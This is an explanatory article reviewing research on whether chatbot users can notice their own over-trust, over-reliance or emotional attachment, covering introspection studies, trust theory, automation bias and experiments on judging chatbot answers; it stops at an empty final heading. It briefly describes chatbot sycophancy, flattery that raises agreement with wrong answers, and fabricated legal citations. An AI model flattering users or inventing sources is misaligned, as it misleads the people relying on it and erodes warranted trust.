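# Whether users can tell when they over-trust a chatbot or have become attached to it

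## What it means to detect one's own over-trust or attachment

A chatbot is a computer program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. Most current chatbots, including ChatGPT and Gemini, run on large language models, which are trained on huge amounts of text to produce fluent replies. People ask chatbots for facts, advice and help with work. Some also turn to them for company, often through companion apps such as Replika. Users may believe answers they shouldn't, or form a bond with the chatbot that starts to harm them in some way. The usual advice for both problems is to stay alert, check the answers, remember that the chatbot is a machine, and notice if the habit is becoming hard to control.

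That advice assumes that users can tell when something has gone wrong, which takes several abilities. Someone could be good at one of them and very bad at another. Users have to judge whether an answer is reliable and how heavily they lean on such answers. They have to notice a growing bond and their own anthropomorphism, which means attributing feelings, intentions or understanding to something that is not human. They also have to notice sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user regardless of what is true or wise. Sycophancy is one form of persuasive design, which here means any feature that changes users' beliefs or prolongs their use, whether its makers intended it or it emerged from training. Users have to notice the other forms too, and then act on what they have noticed.

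### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude, the expectation that a system will help when one cannot be sure that it will. *Verification Without Distrust* (Pyae, 2026) applies a similar definition, taken from older research on automation, to chatbots. Reliance is a behaviour, acting on or adopting what the system says. The two usually occur together, but a person can rely on a chatbot while trusting it very little. For example, a student with ten minutes to a deadline may paste in a chatbot's paragraph while doubting every line of it.

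Over-trust means trusting a system more than its actual reliability on the task warrants, so it can't be identified from the level of trust alone. Great confidence in a chatbot that is nearly always right about Spanish grammar is justified, but the same confidence about a drug dose may not be. Over-reliance is the corresponding behaviour of following the output when it is wrong, or using it where one's own judgement would have done better. Biswas and Lin (2026) note in *Signals, Evidence, and Context* that appropriate reliance also depends on the accuracy of the advice and on the task. A person can over-trust a chatbot for months before an error comes up, and until then they have no experience that would reveal the over-trust.

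### Attachment and dependence

Attachment is an emotional bond marked by seeking closeness, turning to the other for comfort and feeling distress at separation. Psychologists add a fourth marker, the "secure base", which means feeling secure enough in the bond to go out and do other things. The HBS AI Institute's *The Attachment Science Behind AI Companions* summarises a May 2026 working paper in which Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School argues that users of companion apps show all four. In one study he draws on, 14 Replika users made the conversations part of routines such as lunch or bedtime. In another, Replika users rated their relationship with the companion as closer than any human relationship except one with a family member.

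Attachment to a chatbot is not an error in itself. People become attached to pets, and De Freitas distinguishes secure attachment from a dysfunctional kind that brings anxiety. Emotional dependence goes beyond attachment and means a need for the chatbot that is hard to control or that crowds out other parts of life. Enjoyment is a poor guide to dependence, because how much people like an experience can differ from how much they want to return to it.

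Over-trust can be measured against how often a chatbot's answers are right, but there is no correct amount of attachment to compare a user's against. Calling someone "too attached" therefore requires a criterion, usually loss of control, displacement of other things (sleep, friends, work) or harm. These criteria do not identify the same people. Counting hours would flag a widower who talks to a companion chatbot for two hours every evening, even if he could stop and gives up nothing he cares about. It would miss a student who chats for only twenty minutes a night but has tried to quit four times, whom a loss-of-control criterion would flag. A user who denies being too attached may lack insight, or may be applying a different criterion from the researcher's.

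### Hits, misses and false alarms

A hit is noticing a problem that exists, a miss is failing to notice it, and a false alarm is suspecting a problem that doesn't exist. Someone who always suspects a problem will never miss one, so a high hit rate alone doesn't show that a person can tell when a problem exists. Reliable detection requires many hits and few false alarms.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 users are emotionally dependent on a chatbot, and that all 1,000 answer a short self-check.

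| | Flag themselves | Do not flag themselves | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependent | 70 (hits) | 30 (misses) | 100 |
| Not dependent | 135 (false alarms) | 765 | 900 |
| Total | 205 | 795 | 1,000 |

Even with a hit rate of 70% and a false-alarm rate of only 15%, just 70 of the 205 people who flag themselves are dependent, or about a third, and another 30 dependent people wrongly conclude that they are not. This happens because the base rate is low. Only 100 of the 1,000 users are dependent, so the 135 false alarms from the other 900 outnumber the 70 hits. If 300 of the 1,000 were dependent and both rates stayed the same, there would be 210 hits and 105 false alarms, and two thirds of the flags would be right.

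The self-check is still informative. If 205 people flagged themselves at random, only about 20 of the dependent users would be among them. The percentage of correct answers doesn't show this, because the self-check classifies 835 people correctly, while a rule that declared everybody fine would classify 900 correctly.

The same scoring applies to single answers, where doubting a wrong answer is a hit and doubting a right one is a false alarm. Researchers studying single answers also use the terms metacognition, which means monitoring and judging one's own thinking, and calibration, which is the match between how confident someone is and how often they are right. A well-calibrated user can still miss errors. For example, a user who feels 80% sure of every answer in a batch that is 80% correct is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell which answers are wrong.

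### What to compare a self-report with

Filling in such a table requires knowing who really is dependent, or whose trust really is excessive. There are three main yardsticks, all imperfect.

Behaviour is one kind of evidence. Biswas and Lin used a language model to classify 489,283 pairs of a chatbot answer and the user's next message. When users engaged with a checkable claim or recommendation, they asked for support or disputed the answer 28.7% of the time. Such records capture behaviour without relying on self-report, but they do not show how much users privately trust the chatbot, whether they checked an answer elsewhere, such as with a search engine, or whether they were right to object.

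Outcomes are a second measure of over-reliance and dependence. They work well for over-reliance, because a researcher can set questions with known answers and count how often people follow the chatbot's wrong answers. Outcomes are harder to interpret when studying dependence. If a heavy user sees less of their friends, the chatbot may have displaced the friends, or loneliness may have led the user to the chatbot.

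The third is later regret, which depends on whether the person, looking back, endorses how they used the system. This relies on the user's own values, which matters where there is no correct amount of attachment. But it also relies on memory, because people can't regret a change of mind they don't remember. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which high-school students discussed the busing of pupils to integrate schools with a persuasive participant planted by the experimenters. Most of those who had favoured busing came out against it. They then recalled having been, on average, against it before the discussion, even though the experimenters had warned them that they would check the original answers.

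A questionnaire alone supplies only self-reports. *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind*, a paper on training introspection, states that researchers must compare people's reports about their own minds with objective evidence to measure how accurate those reports are. In Pyae's survey of 153 frequent chatbot users, most of them students, about 67% agreed that they double-check chatbot information before acting on it, and there was almost no correlation between trust and checking (0.01). This hints that trusting and checking can coexist, but the survey cannot show whether the people who report checking actually do so.

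The gap between Pyae's 67% and the 28.7% in the chat records does not show that users overrate themselves. The first figure is the share of people who agreed with a general statement about themselves, while the second is a share of replies from different users and leaves out any checking done off-screen. A fair test would compare a person's self-report with the record of what that person did on the same task.

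### Reasons to doubt introspection

Psychologists have run such tests outside chatbot research, and the best-known results are discouraging. In a supposed consumer survey, Nisbett and Wilson asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the interviewers asked directly whether it might have mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

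Nisbett and Wilson argue that people who say why they did something are usually judging what would be a plausible cause, not inspecting the process that led to it. People cite a stocking's knit or weave, rather than its place on the table, because those sound like reasons to prefer it. They describe an experiment by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows in which women read a job applicant's file, rated her, and reported how much various details, such as her looks or a spilled cup of coffee, had affected each rating. For ratings of intelligence, where everybody knows what ought to count, the reports correlated 0.94 with the real effects. For ratings of liking, the correlation was −0.31, so the details the women said mattered more tended to matter less. Outsiders who never saw the file, and guessed how such details would affect them, were about as accurate on every rating. A report should therefore count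 as self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an informed outsider's guess. By that standard, a chatbot user who says "I trust it because it's usually right" may only be giving the explanation anyone would offer.

Nisbett and Wilson's doubts about introspection are narrower than their reputation, however. They accept that people know what they are attending to, feeling and planning, and know it better than observers do. So a user may be right that she misses her chatbot when the app is down but wrong about why she keeps going back to it. Nisbett and Wilson also concede that some shoppers may have denied the position effect to avoid looking foolish, and that people might do better if they were coached or were questioned at the moment of choice. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical reply, objects that the stocking study concerns the causes of a decision, while introspection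 is properly about the deciding itself. That may defend introspection as philosophers understand it, but it is little help to a chatbot user who wants to know what is swaying her, which is a question about causes.

The stronger challenge comes from experiments in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025). People made 100 choices between homes to rent, or between films, each described by nine attributes. They then reported how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers estimated the actual weights from the choices. The average correlation between reported and estimated weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 for films. Decision scientists had predicted 0.44 for the homes. Observers who saw all of a person's choices, and were paid for accuracy, judged the weights less accurately than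 that person had. Participants' advantage over observers meets Nisbett and Wilson's own standard, and it counts against their view that accurate reports never come from introspection.

It is less clear how far this applies to chatbots, because participants saw the nine attributes on the screen and were told to watch how they chose. Nobody had considered position on a table as a possible influence, and people probably don't consider a chatbot's confident tone as one either. Individual accuracy also ranged from near perfect to worse than chance, and people's ratings of their own introspective insight did not predict it.

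People also exempt themselves from errors that they readily see in others. In *The Bias Blind Spot* (2002), Pronin, Lin and Ross asked 91 Stanford students to compare themselves with the average Stanford student on traits such as objectivity and selfishness, and 79 rated themselves better than average overall. The researchers then described this tendency, said that 70–80% of people show it, and asked how objective measures would compare with the ratings. Only 24% of the 79 accepted that they had rated themselves too favourably, while 63% stood by their ratings and 13% thought they had been too modest. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because roughly half of any group is above its median. Many of those who stood by their ratings may have been right, and nobody can tell which ones without an independent measure of each student. Still, the result suggests that after a general warning about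 a bias, most people believe that it applies to someone else.

The blind spot does not cover every failing. When Pronin and colleagues asked about procrastination, fear of public speaking and underestimating how long a task will take, people did not rate themselves as less prone than their peers. People notice these failings at the time or soon after. Pronin (2007), in *Perception and misperception of bias in human judgment*, attributes the blind spot partly to people searching their own thoughts for signs of bias, when bias mostly works outside awareness. If that is right, users should find it easier to notice that they stayed up until three in the morning with a chatbot than that its agreeable manner has raised their opinion of its answers.

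### Trust as a question no longer asked

Philosophers offer a different reason for doubt, based on the nature of trust rather than the weakness of introspection. Annette Baier, whose 1986 work set the terms of the modern debate, distinguished trust from reliance by how people react when they are let down. A lecturer who uses a colleague's daily walk past the door as a signal to leave for class is disappointed if the colleague stays at home one day, but feels betrayed if the colleague had promised to knock and didn't. For Baier, trusting someone involves ascribing goodwill to them, while people can at most rely on objects. On her account, someone who trusts a chatbot in this sense is treating it as something that can wish them well.

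In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, Nguyen argues that there is a second form of trust that needs no goodwill. Trusting something in this sense means relying on it without questioning whether it is reliable. A climber who trusts a rope has stopped wondering whether it will hold. Someone crossing a muddy field full of gopher holes relies on the ground at every step but doesn't trust it, because they keep testing it. Nguyen extends this to search engines and phones, and adds that such trust is often reasonable because nobody has time to question everything.

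If Nguyen is right, over-trust is hard for users to detect in themselves, because they would have to notice that they have stopped asking a question. Occasional checking doesn't rule it out. Nguyen describes trust as a general disposition not to question, which can survive interruptions, so a user who looks up one answer in twenty may still trust the other nineteen without question.

### Epistemic vigilance

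However, people are generally not easy to fool. In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argue that because speakers' interests often differ from their listeners', communication would stop benefiting listeners if they believed everything they were told. They infer that humans have mental mechanisms for filtering what others tell them. They see this vigilance as the opposite of blind trust but compatible with ordinary trust. They compare it to a crowded street, where people walk at ease among strangers because everyone keeps a low-level watch for collisions, mostly without being aware of it.

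The opposing view is that people believe first and check later. Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues taught volunteers supposed facts about Hopi words ("A Monishna is a star"), each followed by the word TRUE or FALSE. Volunteers who were distracted when that word appeared tended to remember false statements as true. Sperber and colleagues reply that the volunteers had no reason to care what a Monishna is. When other researchers used statements whose falsity would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father", automatic acceptance disappeared. This is a good reply, but it shows only that people can withhold belief when something is at stake. The wider theory remains a proposal, which Sperber and colleagues present as a way of organising research rather than as a detailed case.

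They also acknowledge that the filter is rough. A good informant must be competent and well-meaning, and both qualities can vary with the topic and the occasion. Tracking this precisely takes effort, so people commonly rely on general impressions. In one study they cite, judgements of trustworthiness made after seeing a face for a tenth of a second correlated 0.73 with judgements made without a time limit. People are also poor at detecting lies from a speaker's behaviour, even with training.

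Nguyen's account and that of Sperber and colleagues can both be right, since people may stay vigilant in the background after they stop consciously questioning a source. But this background vigilance is directed at the speaker and the claim, so it might lead a user to reject a suspicious answer without thinking about their own habits. Following the usual advice to be vigilant takes deliberate effort, part of which is noticing that one's own vigilance has slackened. The theory of epistemic vigilance does not imply that people can do that.

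## Judging when a chatbot's answer is unreliable

Noticing a bad answer should be easier than noticing one's own bad habit. Most people know that chatbots make mistakes, but knowing this isn't enough to identify which answers are wrong. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of a representative sample of 1,503 people in the United States. In the survey, 70% said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, and only 11% found its results very trustworthy.

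### Scoring appropriate reliance

A measure of how well users judge a chatbot's answers has to count the correct answers they reject (under-reliance) as well as the wrong answers they accept (over-reliance). *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, uses a definition that covers both errors. People rely appropriately if they can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference.

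Suppose a chatbot is right 95% of the time and a user asks it 1,000 questions. She accepts 98% of the right answers and 90% of the wrong ones.

| | Accepts | Rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 931 | 19 | 950 |
| Wrong answers | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Total | 976 | 24 | 1,000 |

She judges 936 answers correctly, fewer than the 950 she would get right by accepting them all. She accepts 45 of the 50 wrong answers. Among the answers she accepts, 4.6% are wrong, compared with 5% of all the answers, so her judgement removes very little of the risk.

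She also seldom catches an error. If she asks ten questions a day, she catches one every 20 days. Judging by the errors she has caught, she would think the chatbot is wrong once in 200 answers, when it is really wrong once in 20. The errors she misses don't correct this impression unless they cause trouble later.

Many experiments ask people how confident they are in each answer instead of asking them to accept or reject it. Researchers often summarise the ratings with the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The decisions of the user in the table have an AUC of 0.54, if ties count as half.

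### Cues in the answer

Real people have done about as badly at judging answers on subjects they know little about. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 122 people to judge answers from three models. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions. Each participant read 40 answers with the model's explanations and estimated the probability that each was correct. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, the probability it assigned to its answer, which users normally don't see.

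The models' internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with AUCs between 0.75 and 0.78. Participants did worse, with AUCs between 0.59 and 0.60, and they overestimated how often the models were right. The models therefore contained useful information about which answers were doubtful, but their explanations did not convey it. Steyvers and colleagues suggest two possible causes but did not test them. Training on human preferences may reward long and convincing explanations, or a model that has committed to an answer may then produce the text that best fits it.

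**Stated confidence** can be a useful cue if it matches the model's internal confidence. In another experiment, with 179 people, Steyvers and colleagues had the models begin their explanations with phrases such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure", and participants' confidence rose and fell accordingly. In the subset of cases where the stated certainty matched the model's internal confidence, participants were better calibrated and better at telling right answers from wrong ones. However, their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate, because they could recognise a doubtful answer without knowing the right one.

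Longer explanations made participants more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The average AUC, where 0.5 is chance, was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when the model gave only its answer and a statement of how sure it was. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (Friedman, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 24 professionals judged GPT-5's answers to 15 critical-thinking questions. Seven of the answers contained planted errors. Participants judged right answers correctly 71–81% of the time, depending on length. They identified wrong answers 54% of the time when the answers were of medium length, but only 25% of the time when they were short and 31% when they were long. The advantage of medium length may not be real, since each length covered only about five questions and the margins of error were wide.

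The low detection rate is more informative. Friedman and colleagues planted each error in the final conclusion and left the preceding reasoning intact, so an attentive reader could have noticed the mismatch without outside knowledge. Most participants still missed it in the short and long answers.

**Warmth** is a poor cue to reliability, because a model can rewrite any answer in a friendlier tone. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) tested the effect of a warm tone in *The Decision to Verify*, using a chatbot based on GPT-4.1. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions with the chatbot's answers, three right and three wrong. Participants were randomly assigned to a neutral version or a warm one that opened with "Amazing question!", used emojis and offered to explore the topic further. When the chatbot was wrong, the odds of agreeing with it were about twice as high in the warm version,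 after adjustment for other factors.

Yazan and colleagues' results don't clearly support their conclusion that warmth matters particularly when the chatbot is wrong. The estimated effect on agreement was almost as large for right answers, where it narrowly missed statistical significance, so warmth may increase agreement in general. Participants with the warm chatbot also did not score significantly worse on the questions it got wrong. Only seven of the 199 participants mentioned warmth when explaining how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot, and four of them gave it as a reason to distrust it.

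**Citations** could be the most useful cue, because a user can open the source and see whether it supports the claim. But chatbots often appeal to authority without providing a source. In the chat records that Biswas and Lin studied, 31.9% of the answers that users engaged with appealed to research, experts or another outside authority, while only 1.33% contained a web address. Whether an answer appealed to authority was almost unrelated to whether it contained a web address. Answers with appeals to authority outnumbered those with web addresses by about 24 to 1, but the method wrongly flagged some answers as appeals, and adjusting for this lowers the ratio to between 10 and 20 to 1. The records may also lack some links that users saw.

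A citation that looks complete can still be false, so it is weak evidence until someone opens the source. Biswas and Lin mention *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a US federal court sanctioned lawyers for submitting fictitious legal authorities generated by AI. A search of a legal database would have exposed the fabrications. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) also concludes that fluent language and citations can hide factual errors.

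### What people already know

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier is more optimistic, arguing in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are not gullible. He says they compare what they hear with what they already believe, and tend to reject what doesn't fit unless the source has earned their trust or gives them a good argument. When people can't evaluate a message properly, he expects them to become stubborn more often than credulous. He points out that propaganda, political campaigns and advertising usually change few minds, and that people tend to give others' advice too little weight.

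If Mercier is right, people who know a subject should rarely believe wrong answers about it. Pyae's respondents, many of whom studied computing or engineering, most often gave mathematical errors and invented references as reasons for doubting chatbots. One had seen a chatbot answer wrongly "with full confidence" when asked whether 9.11 or 9.9 is larger. These accounts show that people with relevant knowledge catch some errors, but not how many they miss.

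A study of radiologists is a better test, although it did not involve a chatbot. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with the help of suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was correct, both very experienced and inexperienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the very experienced ones were right only about 46% of the time, and the inexperienced ones about 20%.

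Knowing a topic helps people judge a chatbot's answers much more than feeling knowledgeable about it does. In the multiple-choice experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, participants who rated their own expertise in a topic highly were not detectably better at judging answers about it. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, people who felt more familiar with a topic were more likely to accept a wrong answer. One question asked which single man-eating animal had caused the most deaths. The chatbot answered a mosquito, but the correct answer was the Champawat tigress. Someone who remembers that mosquitoes kill huge numbers of people might find the chatbot's answer convincing and overlook the words "single man-eating animal".

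This exposes a limit of Mercier's argument. Comparing a claim with existing beliefs filters out errors that conflict with those beliefs, but not errors that agree with them. A user with no relevant beliefs has little to compare the answer with, so the chatbot's past performance becomes the main reason to trust it. Relying on past performance is usually sensible, but it doesn't help the user identify which answers are wrong.

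Knowing about chatbots themselves may help. Participants who were more familiar with terms such as "hallucination" (a model inventing false information) did better when the chatbot was wrong. They were no more likely to check its answers, so Yazan and colleagues suggest these participants were better at evaluating the information they had.

### Rejecting good answers

People also reject good advice. In the same experiment, participants who thought a question was too difficult for the chatbot were less likely to agree with its answer. This helped them when the chatbot was wrong but hurt them when it was right, and the harm was larger than the benefit.

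In *The Judgment Problem Behind AI*, Grawitch describes a study that he and his colleagues ran using a lunar survival exercise. Few people know what would help them survive on the moon, and participants could not easily check the AI's recommendations. Those who considered the AI trustworthy tended to follow its recommendations whether they were good or bad. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable tended to ignore the recommendations, although self-rated expertise was unrelated to performance. Both groups relied on a general impression of the AI or of themselves instead of judging each recommendation.

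Earlier research also found that people can trust algorithms too much or too little. Pyae notes that people sometimes give an algorithm's advice more weight than a human's, and sometimes stop using an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even though it outperforms the human alternative.

This evidence supports Mercier's claim that people don't simply believe whatever they are told. However, indiscriminate scepticism also leads people to reject right answers. For every 100 answers that a user of the 95% accurate chatbot rejected at random, she would avoid about 5 errors and lose about 95 right answers. Overriding the chatbot also helps only if the user has a better answer. In the multiple-choice experiments of Steyvers and colleagues, participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39%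 of those questions.

### Deciding when to check

Users can sometimes look up an answer instead of judging it by its appearance. About 75% of the people Kelley and colleagues asked about checking said they check the output at least some of the time. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) cites less encouraging surveys, including one in which fewer than one in three users verified AI-generated content and another in which 66% of employees trusted output without checking it. These figures may not conflict, because a person who checks some answers may accept many others unchecked.

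Pyae argues that checking is often a routine, like proofreading, rather than a sign of distrust. This would explain why trust and checking were almost uncorrelated in that survey. When asked what they always verify, 68.0% of respondents chose factual content, 51.6% numbers and 36.6% creative ideas. One person wrote that they usually trusted the chatbot's response but always checked it. However, trust and checking may not be truly uncorrelated. When Pyae excluded five people who gave every item the same rating, the correlation became slightly negative (−0.12), though still not statistically significant.

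One advantage of a routine is that it doesn't depend on the user sensing that something is wrong. If the user in the table checked a random 200 of her 1,000 answers against a reliable source, she would find about 10 of the 50 errors. That is twice as many as she caught by judging the answers herself, although it would take 200 searches. She could do better by focusing on the kinds of question where the chatbot is often wrong or where an error would do serious harm.

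Yazan and colleagues used a browser extension to log the pages that participants visited during the experiment. Each question came with a button that opened a web search. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited ordinary web pages for all six questions and 63 did so for none. Participants were more likely to visit web pages when they thought a question was too hard for the chatbot, but neither the chatbot's warmth nor the correctness of its answer had a detectable effect on whether they checked.

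Yazan and colleagues found that people who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to visit ordinary web pages, which conflicts with Pyae's result. Their browser logs are better evidence of checking than a questionnaire, and they measured trust with four questions, while Pyae used one. But they asked those questions after the task, when participants had already seen three wrong answers. Distrust may therefore have been a cause of checking for some people and a result of it for others, so it is unclear how far checking is independent of trust.

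Checking an answer helps only if it exposes errors, and in this experiment visiting more ordinary web pages did not predict better answers. That result probably reflects the questions more than web searches in general, because the researchers chose topics on which sources conflicted and took the chatbot's wrong answers from common misleading search results. Participants who consulted other AI tools more often were more accurate overall. However, individual participants did no better on questions where they consulted those tools more than usual, so the difference may reflect the kind of people who use several tools.

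Users also checked and disputed answers much more in some everyday conversations than in others. Biswas and Lin looked at conversations with at least five replies to a checkable claim or recommendation. In the most scrutinized tenth of these conversations, users questioned or disputed more than 70% of the answers, compared with 28.7% across all the records. Such conversations were more common in technical help than in writing, perhaps because errors are easier to notice in a broken program than in a polished paragraph. Features of an answer, such as expressions of uncertainty or appeals to authority, were weak predictors of whether the user would question it.

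Some of those users asked for a source, while others only asked whether the chatbot was sure. Asking the chatbot to confirm its answer is a weak check because the same system produces both the answer and the confirmation.

### When errors become rare

People who supervise reliable machines have a related problem. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews research on two kinds of failure. Automation complacency is poor monitoring of an automated system that occurs when other tasks compete for the operator's attention. Automation bias is the tendency to act on a decision aid's wrong advice or to overlook a problem that the aid failed to flag.

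Complacency and automation bias affect experts as well as beginners. Parasuraman and Manzey found that simple practice does not overcome complacency, and that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias. They attribute both problems largely to attention. In a flight simulation study that Parasuraman and two colleagues published in 1993, people had to steer, manage fuel and watch for failures in an automated system. They were much worse at detecting failures when the system's reliability stayed constant than when it varied. When monitoring was their only task, they detected failures well in both conditions. They could notice the failures, but when they had other work to do, they stopped watching a consistent system carefully enough.

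Checking less can be reasonable when errors are rare. If a check takes two minutes and the chatbot is right 95% of the time, a user who checks answers at random will spend 40 minutes, on average, for every error she finds. At 99% accuracy, she will spend 200 minutes, which is far too long for film recommendations but may be worthwhile for drug doses. But a user who has stopped checking film recommendations may also stop checking drug doses without deciding to.

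How well these findings apply to chatbots is uncertain. A pilot monitors a system continuously and may have only seconds to react, while a chatbot user can usually stop and reread an answer. But someone using a chatbot to finish a report before a deadline is also dividing their attention between tasks, which is when complacency occurs.

Newer models make fewer errors, which changes how to interpret the older experiments. The models that Steyvers and colleagues used answered only 50–63% of the selected questions correctly, partly because the researchers deliberately included many on which the models had low confidence. Yazan and colleagues planned to use questions that earlier chatbots with web search had answered badly, but found that current models could answer most of them correctly. They wrote five of their six questions themselves, looking for topics where sources conflicted or a small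 detail mattered. Friedman and colleagues inserted errors deliberately.

The finding that people overestimate chatbots is the most likely to be out of date. Someone who expects 80% of answers to be right overestimates a model that is right 55% of the time but underestimates one that is right 95% of the time. The finding that people are poor at telling right answers from wrong ones is less likely to be out of date, because higher accuracy does not by itself make the remaining errors easier to see. Errors may become harder to see if the obvious ones disappear first. Experiments in which half the answers are wrong may make participants more suspicious than they would be in everyday use.

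Users still accept fewer wrong answers when the model is better. If the user in the table kept accepting 90% of wrong answers, then in 1,000 questions she would accept 360 wrong answers from a chatbot that was right 60% of the time, 45 from one that was right 95% of the time, and 9 from one that was right 99% of the time. Almost all of the improvement would come from the model. With the most accurate chatbot she would catch only one error, so she would have very little chance to learn what its errors look like. Some of the benefit could disappear if she responded by asking harder questions or by trusting the chatbot with decisions where a single error would do more damage.

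## Noticing one's own over-reliance

A user who can't tell which answers are wrong could still protect herself if she knew how heavily she relied on the chatbot and how well she was doing with it. For example, she might slow down when she noticed she was copying answers without thinking. Researchers have mostly tested whether people know how well they are doing, by asking them to estimate their own scores. There is less evidence on whether people know how much they rely on the chatbot.

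### Estimating one's own score

In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (2025), Fernandes, Villa and colleagues gave people 20 multiple-choice reasoning problems from the Law School Admission Test, which American law schools use to select students. In a typical problem, people read a short argument and choose what its author implies. In the first of two studies, 246 people used ChatGPT (GPT-4o) in a panel beside the question. They had to send it at least one message per problem, and they could click a button to copy the whole problem and paste it into the chat. At the end they estimated how many problems they had solved.

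| | People | Actual score | Estimated score | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, with ChatGPT | 246 | 13.0 | 16.5 | 3.5 |
| Study 2, with ChatGPT | 245 | 13.3 | 17.1 | 3.8 |
| Study 2, without ChatGPT | 207 | 9.7 | 13.6 | 3.9 |

ChatGPT helped participants in the first study score higher than the 3,543 people in earlier research, who averaged 9.5 on the same problems without it. But the participants scored slightly lower than ChatGPT alone, which averaged 13.7 over 100 runs.

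In the second study, Fernandes and colleagues tested whether people had estimated carelessly because they had no incentive to be accurate. They promised participants an extra £0.50 if their estimate closely matched their score. This did not reduce the overestimate.

The second study also had its own comparison group, who worked without ChatGPT and overestimated their scores just as much. ChatGPT users scored 3.6 points higher and estimated their scores 3.5 points higher, so on average their estimates reflected the improvement quite accurately, but they misjudged the level they had started from. These results don't fit the headline that HIIT, the researchers' institution, gave the work, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*. The first study, which suggested that AI doubled the bias, compared its participants with people whom other researchers had tested years earlier.

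Overconfidence is common even without AI. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Beyond Awareness*, had 128 people predict strangers' incomes unaided and classed 90.6% of them as overconfident. In a second experiment, they told people whether they were overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated. This information alone did not make people more accurate or better calibrated on later predictions without AI. People who received AI help did improve, but mainly because they adopted the AI's predictions and confidence levels.

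ChatGPT's users may also have overrated ChatGPT more than themselves. In the first law-school study, participants guessed that it would have scored 17.7 alone, 4 points more than it did and about a point more than they estimated for themselves. Someone who believes this and copies most of its answers will expect a high score. That mistake would be over-trust in ChatGPT, and nothing during the task would have revealed it, because participants didn't find out which answers were right.

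Participants had only a weak sense of which of their answers might be wrong. In the first study, they were 82% confident on average when they were right and 77% when they were wrong. The AUC, which measures how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, was 0.62, where 0.5 is chance. In the second study, it was 0.62 with ChatGPT and 0.61 without.

### Skill and AI literacy

In many studies without AI, the people who do worst on a test overestimate their scores the most, while the best performers are more accurate or even underestimate themselves. Psychologists call this the Dunning-Kruger effect. Some argue that it is partly a statistical artefact, because a person who scores 19 out of 20 has almost no room to overestimate. Fernandes and colleagues tried to get around this with a model that gives each person a skill level, θ:

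- expected share of problems solved = Φ(θ)
- expected self-estimate = Φ((θ + b) / σ)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts any number into a proportion between 0 and 1. The bias b raises everyone's estimate. The noise σ measures how poorly estimates follow skill, and a value above 1 pulls the estimates of strong and weak performers toward the middle. A Dunning-Kruger pattern requires b above 0 and σ above 1.

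For the 3,543 people without AI, the researchers estimated b at 0.23 and σ at 1.78. With those values, a person who scores 6 out of 20 would guess that they scored about 9, and a person who scores 17 would guess about 15. For the ChatGPT users in the first study, b was 0.45 and σ was 1.01. The person who scores 6 would still guess about 9, but the person who scores 17 would guess about 19, so both would overestimate themselves. The second study gave a similar result, with σ at 1.53 without ChatGPT and 1.13 with it.

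In the first study, weaker performers still misjudged their scores by more than stronger ones did, so the flattening does not show that they gained insight. The lowest-scoring group solved 10.8 problems and guessed 15.3, while the top group solved 16 and guessed 17.7. ChatGPT also made people's scores more alike, with many close to 14, which left less variation for their estimates to reflect. Fernandes and colleagues accept that AI may have made people equally skilled and equally unaware of how well they had done.

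In both studies, people who reported more technical understanding of AI overestimated their scores slightly more (correlations of 0.21 and 0.20) but did not score higher. Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, told HIIT that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence", but a correlation can't establish cause, and this one accounts for only about 4% of the variation in overestimation. The researchers also measured literacy by asking people to rate themselves, so the result may only mean that people who overrate their knowledge of AI overrate their test scores too.

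Knowledge of AI might still help someone judge a single answer, as it seemed to in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, even if it doesn't help them estimate a total score.

Self-reported vigilance is no better a guide. In *Explaining Too Much?*, a later experiment with 559 people, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) asked participants how much they planned, monitored and evaluated their own thinking while working with AI. The average answer was 4.1 out of 5. People who gave themselves higher ratings were more confident and overestimated their scores slightly more (a correlation of 0.18). On this evidence, users who believe they monitor their own thinking are no more likely to know how well they are doing.

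### Confidence after wrong advice

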